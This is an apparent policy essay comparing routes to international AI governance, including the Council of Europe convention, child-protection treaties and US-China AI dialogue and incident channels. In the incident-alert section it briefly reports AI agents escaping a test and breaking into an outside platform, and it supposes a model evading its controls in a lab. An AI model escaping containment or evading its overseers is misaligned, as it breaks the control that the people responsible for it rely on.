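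The Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The EU ratified in May. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) also records Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification on October 28, and the organization's list for November shows no others.

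The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. It needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states, because the EU is not one. Even if all three arrived in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027. The conference that could adopt protocols will not exist until it does.

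#### Two exemptions

The best account of the negotiations is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a Global Public Policy Institute report based on seven interviews, mostly with participants. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission wanted the convention to cover private companies unless a government opted out. American negotiators would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, because domestic law gave them no authority to promise more.

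The Americans prevailed, so although a government must still address the risks from other companies, it can choose whether to apply the convention's rules to them or take "other appropriate measures." Norway has declared that it will apply the rules. Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. Companies seem to have realized early that they had little to fear. Hoxtell notes that their attendance dropped considerably after negotiators released a consolidated draft in July 2023.

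On national security, the Americans wanted wider coverage, so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. But the EU's member states guard their control over security policy and gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it, so the convention exempts national security.

Each side therefore removed the part the other wanted to keep. Hoxtell concludes that the exemptions leave gaps where AI poses some of the greatest threats to rights, and thinks the convention is unlikely to become the dominant global framework. Negotiators accepted the exemption for companies largely to get the United States to sign. It did, but Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely.

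The convention process produced HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights and democracy, which the Council of Europe developed with Britain's Alan Turing Institute. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training session on it in June 2025, and any government can use it without signing the convention. Nobody outside a government checks its assessments, so HUDERIA is not a form of verification, but a later treaty could reuse it.

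Villalobos and Maas would not accept the convention as a fair test of their idea. They criticize its exemptions, its limited attention to advanced models and its membership rules, which let countries outside the original group join only if all the parties consent. Their hybrid would impose firmer duties, but largely on AI developers, and even a group of mostly like-minded democracies could not agree to bind private companies.

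### Where child-protection rules would fit

The hybrid narrows the dispute over where to start, because the same rules against AI-made abuse images could be a standalone treaty, the first protocol to a framework, or a specific duty in the framework itself. A protocol could also be open to states that stay out of the framework.

| Where the rules go | Who can accept them | When they can take effect | What can follow |
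|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone treaty | Any state the treaty admits | Once enough states ratify | New talks on other harms, if governments start them |
| Closed protocol | Parties to the framework only | With or after the framework | The framework's conference takes up another harm |
| Open protocol | Other states too | Earlier, if the drafters allow it | The same, but some protocol members have no vote in the conference |
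| The framework itself | Every party must | With the framework | The same, with every party already bound |

Most protocols are open only to countries that have joined the framework convention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 120 governments would accept the child-protection rules but only 70 of them would join an AI framework. Such a protocol would lose at least 50 countries, and offenders could host images or run image generators in any of them. In return, the 70 would already have a conference where they could discuss the next harm.

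Supporters of a framework might hope that some of the 50 would join it to gain access to the protocol, for instance to get faster help from foreign police. That could work, but it means withholding help in child abuse cases to pressure governments over unrelated AI rules. Many of the police forces and charities that campaign for the protocol would probably object.

Opening the protocol to states outside the convention avoids most of this problem. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it ratified the 1995 agreement on fish stocks that implements part of it. It has also joined two optional protocols to the Convention on the Rights of the Child without joining the convention itself. An open AI protocol could attract governments that reject broad AI rules, but it would do the least to bring those governments into broader agreement, because they would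 remain outside the conference where later subjects came up.

The Council of Europe's convention would be an awkward parent treaty for a child-protection protocol at present. A protocol that depended on the convention could not take effect before it, and would have to spell out the duties on companies that the convention leaves to each government. The convention's exemption for national security would matter much less, since police can act against abuse images without inspecting military systems. For the same reason, a successful protocol would do little to narrow the exemption, which would matter a great deal in an agreement on frontier AI.

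A standalone treaty does not rule out a framework later. Its drafters could include a clause letting the treaty's conference propose protocols on other AI harms or cooperate with a future AI convention. If reluctant governments accepted such a clause, the treaty would differ from a hybrid mainly in imposing no general commitments on AI at the start.

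## The case that narrow treaties displace broad ones

A standalone treaty could include a clause inviting its members to take up other AI harms later, but the members might ignore it for several reasons. Voters may worry less about AI once governments have dealt with a harm they can see. The few diplomats and experts who understand AI may have no time for a second negotiation. Ministers may cite the first treaty as proof that they have acted. And governments that dislike strict rules may steer the remaining questions to whichever body has the weakest ones.

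Researchers have used experiments, mostly about climate policy, to test the effect on voters. The evidence on diplomats' time, ministers' claims and the choice of forum comes mainly from the history of treaties.

### When voters feel reassured

In 2019 the behavioral scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether a small climate measure lowers support for a large one. The small measure was a "nudge" that would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out, and the large one was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. In the first experiment, 201 people imagined they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the tax, and 70% accepted it. The rest could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and 55% chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge.

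Later experiments changed the wording, the order of the decisions and the participants. In the last three rows of the table, everyone decided on both measures and only the order differed.

| Comparison | People | Support for tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost to households | 399 | 46% | 38% |
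| Green nudge, same stress on cost | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement-savings nudge, same stress on cost | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of decisions | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order, alumni of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Order, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Across the climate comparisons, the nudge lowered support for the tax by about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest effect. Three of the drops (in both repeats and the final experiment) could be due to chance. More than half of the alumni surveyed had held jobs that influence policy, and the alumni reacted much like everyone else.

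The retirement nudge left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have treated the green nudge as a partial solution to the problem the tax addresses. If voters see abuse images and frontier AI as separate problems, a treaty on one should do little to reduce pressure for a treaty on the other. But seeing them as separate would also make it harder for a child-safety coalition to bring its supporters into talks on frontier AI. Campaigners who persuade the public that both are part of a single AI problem may gain those supporters, but they also make it easier for people to feel that governments have already dealt with it.

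In the final experiment, some participants read that the nudge would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. Of these participants, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the nudge first without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed. A government launching a child-protection treaty could also say that the treaty does not cover frontier AI. But the participants read the information moments before they decided, whereas voters would have to remember it for years.

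#### Newer tests

*Costly Distractions*, a follow-up by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), suggests that measures aimed at individuals compete for attention with broader reforms. In five experiments, people who had just read about individual-level measures proposed more of them when asked for their own ideas. They also rated broader reforms as less effective.

In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) did not find this effect. They asked 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and about 625 members of the Australian public to rate climate policies. Some people saw mostly or only lifestyle changes, while others saw mostly or only government measures. Afterward, the groups supported government climate policy about equally.

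Ghasemi and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Asking people to come up with policies may have led them to repeat what they had just read, or Americans may be quicker to see the two kinds of policy as rivals. The Iranian and student samples also had only about 100 people per group, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. That is less likely for the sample of the Australian public, which had about 200 per group. However, nobody in these experiments had to decide on a tax when a specific, cheaper measure was also available. That decision would be closer to the choice a minister would face between two treaties.

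A narrow treaty may also be more likely to displace a broad one when more states join it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programs run by companies. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. If treaties work the same way, one that almost every state joins would reassure people more than one with 20 members. That would weaken the case for starting with child protection, which is attractive partly because so many governments might join.

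The effect can also run the other way. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found in two studies that when companies announced changes to their practices, public support for a law requiring those changes could rise, depending on people's politics. The announcement may have drawn people's attention to a problem they had not thought about. But a law requiring what companies already do is a smaller step than moving from a treaty on abuse images to one on frontier AI.

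#### Does worry about one AI risk reduce worry about another?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human survival, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

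Reading about threats to survival raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

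The displacement claim is that attention to a present harm reduces pressure to deal with catastrophic risks, and Hoes and Gilardi tested the reverse. Their result counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide among its dangers. It cannot show whether people worry less once governments act, because no participants read that governments had acted. In this comparison, Hoes and Gilardi also measured beliefs about risk rather than support for a treaty.

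Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, much of the public pressure for any AI rules comes from concern about these harms, and a treaty that dealt with one of them would reduce that pressure. The reduction might be small, since a treaty on abuse images, for example, would still leave people worried about their jobs. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests may have reduced public pressure more, because it dealt with the fallout that had alarmed people most and left underground testing legal.

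### Few specialists and many meetings

A foreign ministry that wanted a say on AI in 2026 had to send people to Geneva in July, Paris in early November and Bridgetown two weeks later, and none of these meetings was a treaty negotiation. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes the same problem in environmental law, where it is called treaty congestion. Governments have concluded hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings, reports and secretariats, and poorer countries struggle to take part in all of them. In AI, Cihon and colleagues already saw civil society groups struggling to afford to attend scattered meetings, and international organizations each having to find their own machine learning experts.

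How many people a narrow treaty would draw away from work on a broad one depends on who negotiates it. Justice ministries and police forces would probably lead talks on AI-generated child sexual abuse images, and few of their staff would otherwise be working on frontier AI. A treaty on AI and biological weapons would need many of the same people as a broad one. Even the child-protection talks would need a few machine learning experts if they covered developers' duties, because someone would have to judge whether a company could have stopped its model from producing the images.

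The United States and China can staff several negotiations at once, so if they stay out of a broad treaty, it will be for other reasons. A shortage of specialists is more likely to keep smaller countries from shaping a broad treaty than to keep the two most important countries from agreeing to it.

A single large institution would not necessarily save time either. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that creating one could use up scarce political attention and move discussions away from bodies that already have experience.

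### A clean record as proof of action

Companies sometimes adopt a mild rule to avoid a strict one. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) gives the example of JUUL, the e-cigarette maker, which restricted sales of its sweet and fruity flavors in the hope of preventing a ban on all flavors or on sales in stores. Corporate opponents of regulation and taxes have also long encouraged people to see social problems as matters of individual behavior, according to *The i-frame and the s-frame*, a critique of behavioral policy. A government that opposed audits of frontier models could similarly support a child-protection treaty in the hope of avoiding a broader one that required audits.

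The treaty would be especially useful for this purpose if every party complied with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain why full compliance can mislead. They imagine a school board member who supports cuts to music education. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

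Governments also choose which agreements to negotiate, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore propose comparing treaties by depth, meaning how much a treaty requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. SALT II, the 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, required both sides to cut launchers but let their total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Both could have complied while continuing much of the buildup they had planned.

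#### Why deeper treaties need more enforcement

In a model of two countries that each start with a 100% tariff, Downs and colleagues calculate how long one country must suspend the agreement after a violation to make cheating unprofitable. If the agreement cuts tariffs by 5%, two periods are enough. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Beyond a cut of about 37%, even ending the agreement forever would not deter cheating. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a good record under the 5% agreement would be a poor guide to how the same countries would behave under a 37% one.

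Oil tankers show how much enforcement can matter. For more than two decades, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships went far over the limits. From 1978, a new agreement required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and authorities could detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied, although the equipment was expensive.

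Some deep agreements have worked with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that treaties at the end of the Cold War made large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces, though they suspect that political change in the Soviet Union would have led to some of these cuts anyway. They also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more to promote cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

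They think the harm would come from the conclusions people draw from shallow treaties, not from the treaties themselves. If nearly all the parties to an abuse-image treaty already had laws that met its requirements, a government could argue after ten years of full compliance that AI agreements work well without inspections or penalties. Other negotiators who believed this might finish a frontier AI treaty on time but leave out the enforcement it needed.

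### Choosing a convenient forum

When several bodies could deal with a subject, governments tend to favor the one most likely to give them what they want. Cihon and colleagues describe how developing countries wanted to address intellectual property in trade at the UN's trade and development body, but rich countries resisted. The rich countries pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the developing countries' objections. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind, and smaller states have a harder time making them.

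In this case, the rich countries chose a forum with strong enforcement because they wanted to enforce patents and copyrights. On frontier AI, a government that wanted to avoid inspections might instead look for a forum that could issue only guidelines. It might even choose such a forum to satisfy voters who wanted action.

A treaty limited to abuse images would be hard to use to block a broader AI agreement, because its conference of parties would have no authority over frontier models. The risk is greater if drafters give the conference a wider mandate so that the treaty can grow. A government that opposed a stronger AI convention could then argue that the conference should handle the subject, and block any serious proposal there. Drafters could reduce the risk by stating that the conference's mandate does not prevent talks elsewhere and by letting it adopt proposals without unanimity.

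But governments can find a weak forum without a narrow treaty. The United States has its own voluntary accord with companies, and the Paris Call has no inspectors. A broad institution can cause the same problem. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective central body can become "a blockade against better efforts", and they do not conclude that governments should always prefer one large institution to several smaller ones. Trade agreements eventually came together in the World Trade Organization, though that took decades.

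### How much displacement would cancel the gain?

Even if displacement happens, starting narrow may still be worthwhile. Let *n* be the benefit of the narrow treaty and *B* the benefit of the broad one. Let *p₀* be the chance of getting the broad treaty without the narrow one, and *p₁* the chance with it. Starting narrow pays if

*n* + *p₁B* > *p₀B*, or equivalently *p₁* > *p₀* − *n*/*B*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the narrow treaty is worth 1, the broad treaty is worth 100, and the chance of the broad treaty is 10% without the narrow one. Going straight for the broad treaty is then worth 10 on average. Starting narrow is better as long as it reduces the chance of the broad treaty by less than one percentage point, leaving it above 9%. This calculation assumes that the two benefits add up. If the broad treaty would include the same child-protection rules, the break-even point rises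 slightly, to about 9.1%.

The result depends heavily on how much more the broad treaty is worth:

| Benefit of broad treaty (narrow treaty = 1) | Break-even chance of the broad treaty after starting narrow | Loss the narrow treaty can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10 points |
| 100 | 9% | 1 point |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 0.1 points |

No experiment or historical comparison can detect a change of one percentage point in the chance of a treaty. The carbon-tax experiments found much larger drops in support, but support for a policy can fall by 15 points without changing the chance that governments adopt it by the same amount. Two people could therefore agree on all the evidence about displacement and still disagree about whether to start with narrow treaties, because one thinks a broad treaty would prevent a catastrophe and the other thinks it would only produce more reports.

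The formula also leaves out time. Suppose the broad treaty is useful only if it takes effect before a dangerous capability appears, and each year of delay brings a 10% chance of being too late. A one-year delay lowers the treaty's expected benefit, if it is adopted, from 100 to 90. With the chance of adoption still at 10%, the average loss is 1, which cancels the narrow treaty's entire gain. A second year of delay raises the loss to 1.9. A narrow treaty could therefore do more harm than good by delaying a broad one, even if it leaves the chance of getting the broad one unchanged.

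Delay is a realistic concern. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models how companies, activists and regulators respond to one another, finds that letting companies regulate themselves saves administrative costs but leads to delays. But a narrow treaty could also speed up the broad one, for instance by providing a tested inspection method, and the same calculation would then favor the narrow treaty.

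### When there is little to displace

The usual reply is that governments are not close to a broad AI treaty anyway. Under the same assumptions, if the chance of one were only 0.5%, pursuing it directly would be worth 0.5 on average, so the narrow treaty, worth 1, would be the better choice even if it eliminated that chance. Anyone waiting for global AI governance to emerge from summits may be "waiting for a long time", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal*.

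Working around a stalled negotiation has some precedent. Cihon and colleagues cite the view that a small US-led partnership on clean development helped climate policy by getting voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. The UN talks were deadlocked at the time, so there was less progress for the partnership to disrupt.

The reply is weaker if the chance of a broad treaty could rise suddenly. After a serious AI accident, governments might accept within months a broad treaty they had refused for years. A narrow treaty that looked harmless during the stalemate could then give reluctant governments a reason to wait, or give willing ones a secretariat and a draft to start from.

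The stronger reply is that children have a claim to protection from people who are making sexual images of them now, whatever effect a treaty has on frontier AI. Leaving them unprotected to keep voters worried would use their suffering to build pressure for a broad treaty that might never come. People whom a future AI disaster would harm also have claims, but the mere possibility that a narrow treaty would displace a broad one does not justify withholding help from children who need it today.

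The case for a particular treaty depends on what it would change. It would be worth some risk to a broader agreement if it got evidence to investigators faster or made governments act against offenders they now ignore. A treaty that only repeated laws its members already enforce would do almost nothing to protect children, and ministers could still cite it as proof that they had dealt with AI.

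## The case for dialogue without binding commitments

Governments could sign nothing for now, which would avoid both weak treaties and the argument over which treaty should come first. The United States and China have so far done roughly this. They talk about AI and have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has accepted a binding limit. Two American think tanks defended versions of this approach in 2026, for different reasons.

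### Two reasons to hold back

*AI Dialogue with China*, which the free-market think tank R Street wrote the week before the Beijing summit in May, supports talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes enforceable limits. It cites two treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship tonnage of five powers. By the time Japan pulled out in 1934, the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly built a vast weapons program. R Street expects an AI treaty to fare worse, because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage" and outsiders cannot tell a compliant research program from one that cheats.

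The argument depends on how much an honest country loses when its partner cheats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States gains 3 from a limit on training AI models if China also keeps it, and loses 12 if China secretly ignores it. Signing makes sense only if the chance of cheating is below 20%. Now suppose the United States gains 1 from a hotline if China uses it and loses 0.05 if China doesn't. The hotline would be worth setting up even if the chance that China ignored it were 90%.

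R Street's naval example is weaker than it looks. Battleships are hard to hide, and Japan left openly, with the two years' notice the treaty required, so poor verification does not explain that failure. The US Navy also spent much of the period below its treaty limits because Congress had not paid for the ships. In 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so for a few years the narrow treaty did lead to a broader one. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so it supports the case for inspections at least as much as the case against treaties.

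*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel." Each government would reduce the risks at home because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and talks would help both do so more effectively. The two countries could, for example, share ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its human operators. Some of what they share would also make a rival's models more capable, but Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

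Talks would also show each government what the other is doing. Sheehan expects that, without that information, leaders will assume their rival is racing ahead with no safeguards. American officials could not simply believe a Chinese official who said that Beijing tests for some danger, but a long technical conversation would show whether the Chinese side had thought seriously about it. It might also show that they hadn't, which could speed up the race.

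R Street sees a binding agreement as a danger that talks may drift into, while Sheehan sees it as a bonus that is probably out of reach for now. A reliable method of inspection would therefore answer much of R Street's objection, but Sheehan would still doubt that the two governments were willing to use it.

R Street and Sheehan disagree more about domestic rules. R Street warns that other countries can catch up if the United States volunteers to limit its AI companies. Sheehan wants the United States and China each to act without waiting for the other, and notes that China already requires companies to register and test models and has not seen a dramatic loss of innovation.

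Sheehan's approach works only where self-interest is enough to make each country act. Suppose a safety measure costs a country $6 billion and prevents $4 billion in damage at home and another $4 billion in the other country. Neither government would adopt it alone, since it would spend $6 billion to avoid $4 billion in damage. If both adopted it, each would spend $6 billion and avoid $8 billion in damage. They would need some way to hold each other to the bargain, and parallel action does not provide one. Sheehan concedes that the approach "might well prove insufficient" depending on how the technology develops.

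### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. R Street complains that Beijing sent foreign ministry diplomats rather than engineers and scientists. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although neither government offered the other any way to check that it was doing so.

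Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement on May 19, a few days after Trump's visit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

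Before the Washington summit, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI in remarks at the UN, then wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is," according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The leaders signed no formal agreement on AI at the summit, but *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments afterward said they had agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would also meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

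The channel still lacks basic rules. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But a week later, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that they favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day. In a single interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved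 in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These promises differ, since a drone that chose its own target would break the first but perhaps not the second.

The talks have continued despite some friction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, but the leaders still met. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

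### What a warning can do without inspection

In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the hotline between Washington and Moscow to tell Soviet leaders that American carrier aircraft were flying toward the ship to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt. The warning was useful even without inspectors, because Soviet forces could watch where the planes went.

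An AI alert could work in a similar way. Suppose investigators trace a break-in at a Chinese power company to an American data center. The break-in could be a deliberate attack or the work of a model that got out of a test, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. If Washington quickly sent the times and network addresses involved, Chinese engineers could compare them with their own records and block any remaining access.

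The warning would also affect how Beijing judged American intentions. Suppose Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It believes Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents, but also after 40% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. A warning would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to 69%, while silence would lower it to about 14%.

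Once a channel exists, Beijing could read silence from Washington as guilt, even if an American company had not noticed that its model had escaped or had not told the government. A useful channel therefore needs domestic rules that make developers report incidents quickly, which is closer to Sheehan's program than to R Street's.

A communication channel cannot reveal an incident that one government hides and the other cannot detect. If a model evaded its controls inside a Chinese laboratory but never touched a foreign network, American officials would have no independent evidence to check Beijing's account against. A government can also ignore a hotline, as the Chinese military did during the 2023 balloon incident.

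#### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. The destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after passing close to an American aircraft carrier. Either navy could have mistaken such an accident for the start of a war.

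The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It requires ships to stay out of the other navy's formations and to signal their maneuvers. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each government gives mariners three to five days' warning of dangerous activities on the high seas. The navies exchange information about collisions through their attachés, and officers meet every year to review incidents. The agreement has no inspectors and does not limit the size of either navy.

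In 1985, US Navy Secretary John Lehman judged that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Improved relations in the 1970s may account for some of the drop, but the officers kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The rules were also easy to check, because a captain could see and photograph a violation. A navy that harassed foreign ships could expect the same treatment.

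The agreement covered only the high seas. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. In 1989, 17 years after the first agreement, the two countries signed a broader one that set rules for dangerous encounters between their armed forces, including on land. It still did not limit either country's weapons.

The precedent supports R Street's case against limits on capability, but not its advice to sign nothing. The Incidents at Sea Agreement became binding when the two governments signed it, and it did not need a Senate vote. By contrast, a 1998 agreement between the United States and China set up regular talks on safety at sea but contained no comparable rules of conduct. Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The talks had not prevented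 the collision, though rules might not have prevented it either.

Similar rules for AI might forbid hacking tests on systems connected to the internet, or set a deadline for reporting a model that enters a foreign network. The network's owner could often tell whether the developer's government had met that deadline. Nobody outside the armed forces could easily check compliance with the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions.

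### Would the objection cover a child-protection treaty?

R Street's essay does not discuss child protection, and its main argument hardly applies there. If one government promised to investigate people who make sexual images of children and then did nothing, the countries that kept their promise would not lose a military or technological lead, and they would still have protected some children. A treaty on police cooperation, shared evidence and criminal law would therefore be compatible with R Street's reasoning, even though R Street generally opposes "enforceable limits on AI."

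The objection applies again if the treaty requires AI companies to test their models or restrict who can download them. An American company that complied would bear costs that a foreign competitor might avoid. The cost would be small if companies only had to remove abuse images from training data, and larger if they could not release models that users might modify to generate such images.

R Street would have most reason to object to a clause that let the parties extend the treaty to frontier AI, because its essay warns against this kind of drift. People who want a child-protection treaty mainly as a step toward broader agreement would want the same clause.

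Sheehan's view is more compatible with such a treaty. He doubts that the United States and China can agree on binding rules with "real teeth", but he is referring to advanced AI, on which they compete. A treaty against abuse images might be one of the bonuses he would accept.

### Building verification in stages

R Street cites the difficulty of detecting violations as a reason not to negotiate limits. Scher and colleagues would instead work up to limits in stages, and Roytburg reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed his own sequence to the UN Security Council in September. Under his plan, countries would first adopt small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts, which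 require the least trust.

Amodei's company sells frontier models, and Roytburg points out that the testing requirements such companies favor would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. That is a reason to examine who pays for each stage, but the sequence could still work.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, similarly recommends that the two governments agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat", starting with a narrow definition that they could widen later. It also suggests that the United States might publish research on controlling AI even if China does not, because safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too. R Street's worry about cheating matters little for this proposal, since the United States could gain even if China gave nothing in return.

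Some verification is already possible. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and American experts can test them for dangerous knowledge without Beijing's permission. R Street is therefore too pessimistic about released models. It has a stronger case on secret training runs and models used only inside a company, where outsiders would need access to data centers or some other evidence.

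R Street could answer that governments taking small steps would still drift into a bad treaty, only more slowly. Governments can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what each stage must achieve before the next begins. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the United States would refuse a limit on training until inspections had brought the chance of undetected cheating below 20%. If inspections never became that reliable, it would keep the hotline and decline the treaty.

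Progress through the stages could still be too slow. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who thinks Trump and Xi need only "create political space" by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries. They have now roughly done that. An alert that Chinese or American engineers could check against their own records would be better evidence that the channel works, but neither government can send one reliably until they agree on which incidents to report.

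## Does protecting children make agreement easier?

The United States has ratified only a handful of UN human rights treaties, but two of them protect children. One restricts the use of child soldiers, and the other covers the sale and sexual exploitation of children. Both are optional protocols to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has never ratified. The American record suggests that concern for children can bring a reluctant country into a narrow treaty, but not that the narrow treaty then leads it into a broad one.

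### Two protocols without the convention

The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in November 1989. It covers schooling, health care, family life, criminal justice and much else. Its 196 parties include every UN member except the United States. The US government signed it in February 1995, but no president has sent it to the Senate. Opponents argue that it would weaken parents' authority and let a UN committee judge matters that American law leaves to the states.

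The Assembly adopted the two protocols on May 25, 2000. President Clinton signed both that July, the Senate consented in June 2002, and the United States ratified them on December 23, 2002. About 173 states now belong to the protocol on child soldiers and about 178 to the one on sexual exploitation.

The United States could join both protocols because their final articles do not require a state to have ratified the convention. The sexual exploitation protocol is open to any state that "is a party to the Convention or has signed it", and the United States had signed in 1995. The child soldiers protocol lets any state accede. With each ratification, the United States also stated that it was taking on no obligations under the convention itself.

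Drafters of an AI treaty could copy this wording. A protocol open to signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, would let the United States join even if it never ratified the convention.

In almost 24 years, the protocols have not moved the United States any closer to ratifying the convention. American officials went before the Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors both the convention and the protocols, in 2008, 2013 and 2017. In 2005 the Supreme Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed by minors, which removed one of the clearest conflicts between American law and the convention. Barack Obama called the country's absence embarrassing during his 2008 campaign, but he did not submit the convention to the Senate in his two terms. Opponents' objections about parents and states' rights had nothing to do with child soldiers or abuse images, so good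 experience with the protocols gave them no reason to drop those objections.

There is little sign that the protocols displaced the convention either. The United States had already left the convention unratified for seven years when it ratified the protocols. Doing so may have removed an argument for ratifying the convention, since supporters could no longer say that the country had accepted no UN rules on children, but the convention's prospects in the Senate were poor before and after.

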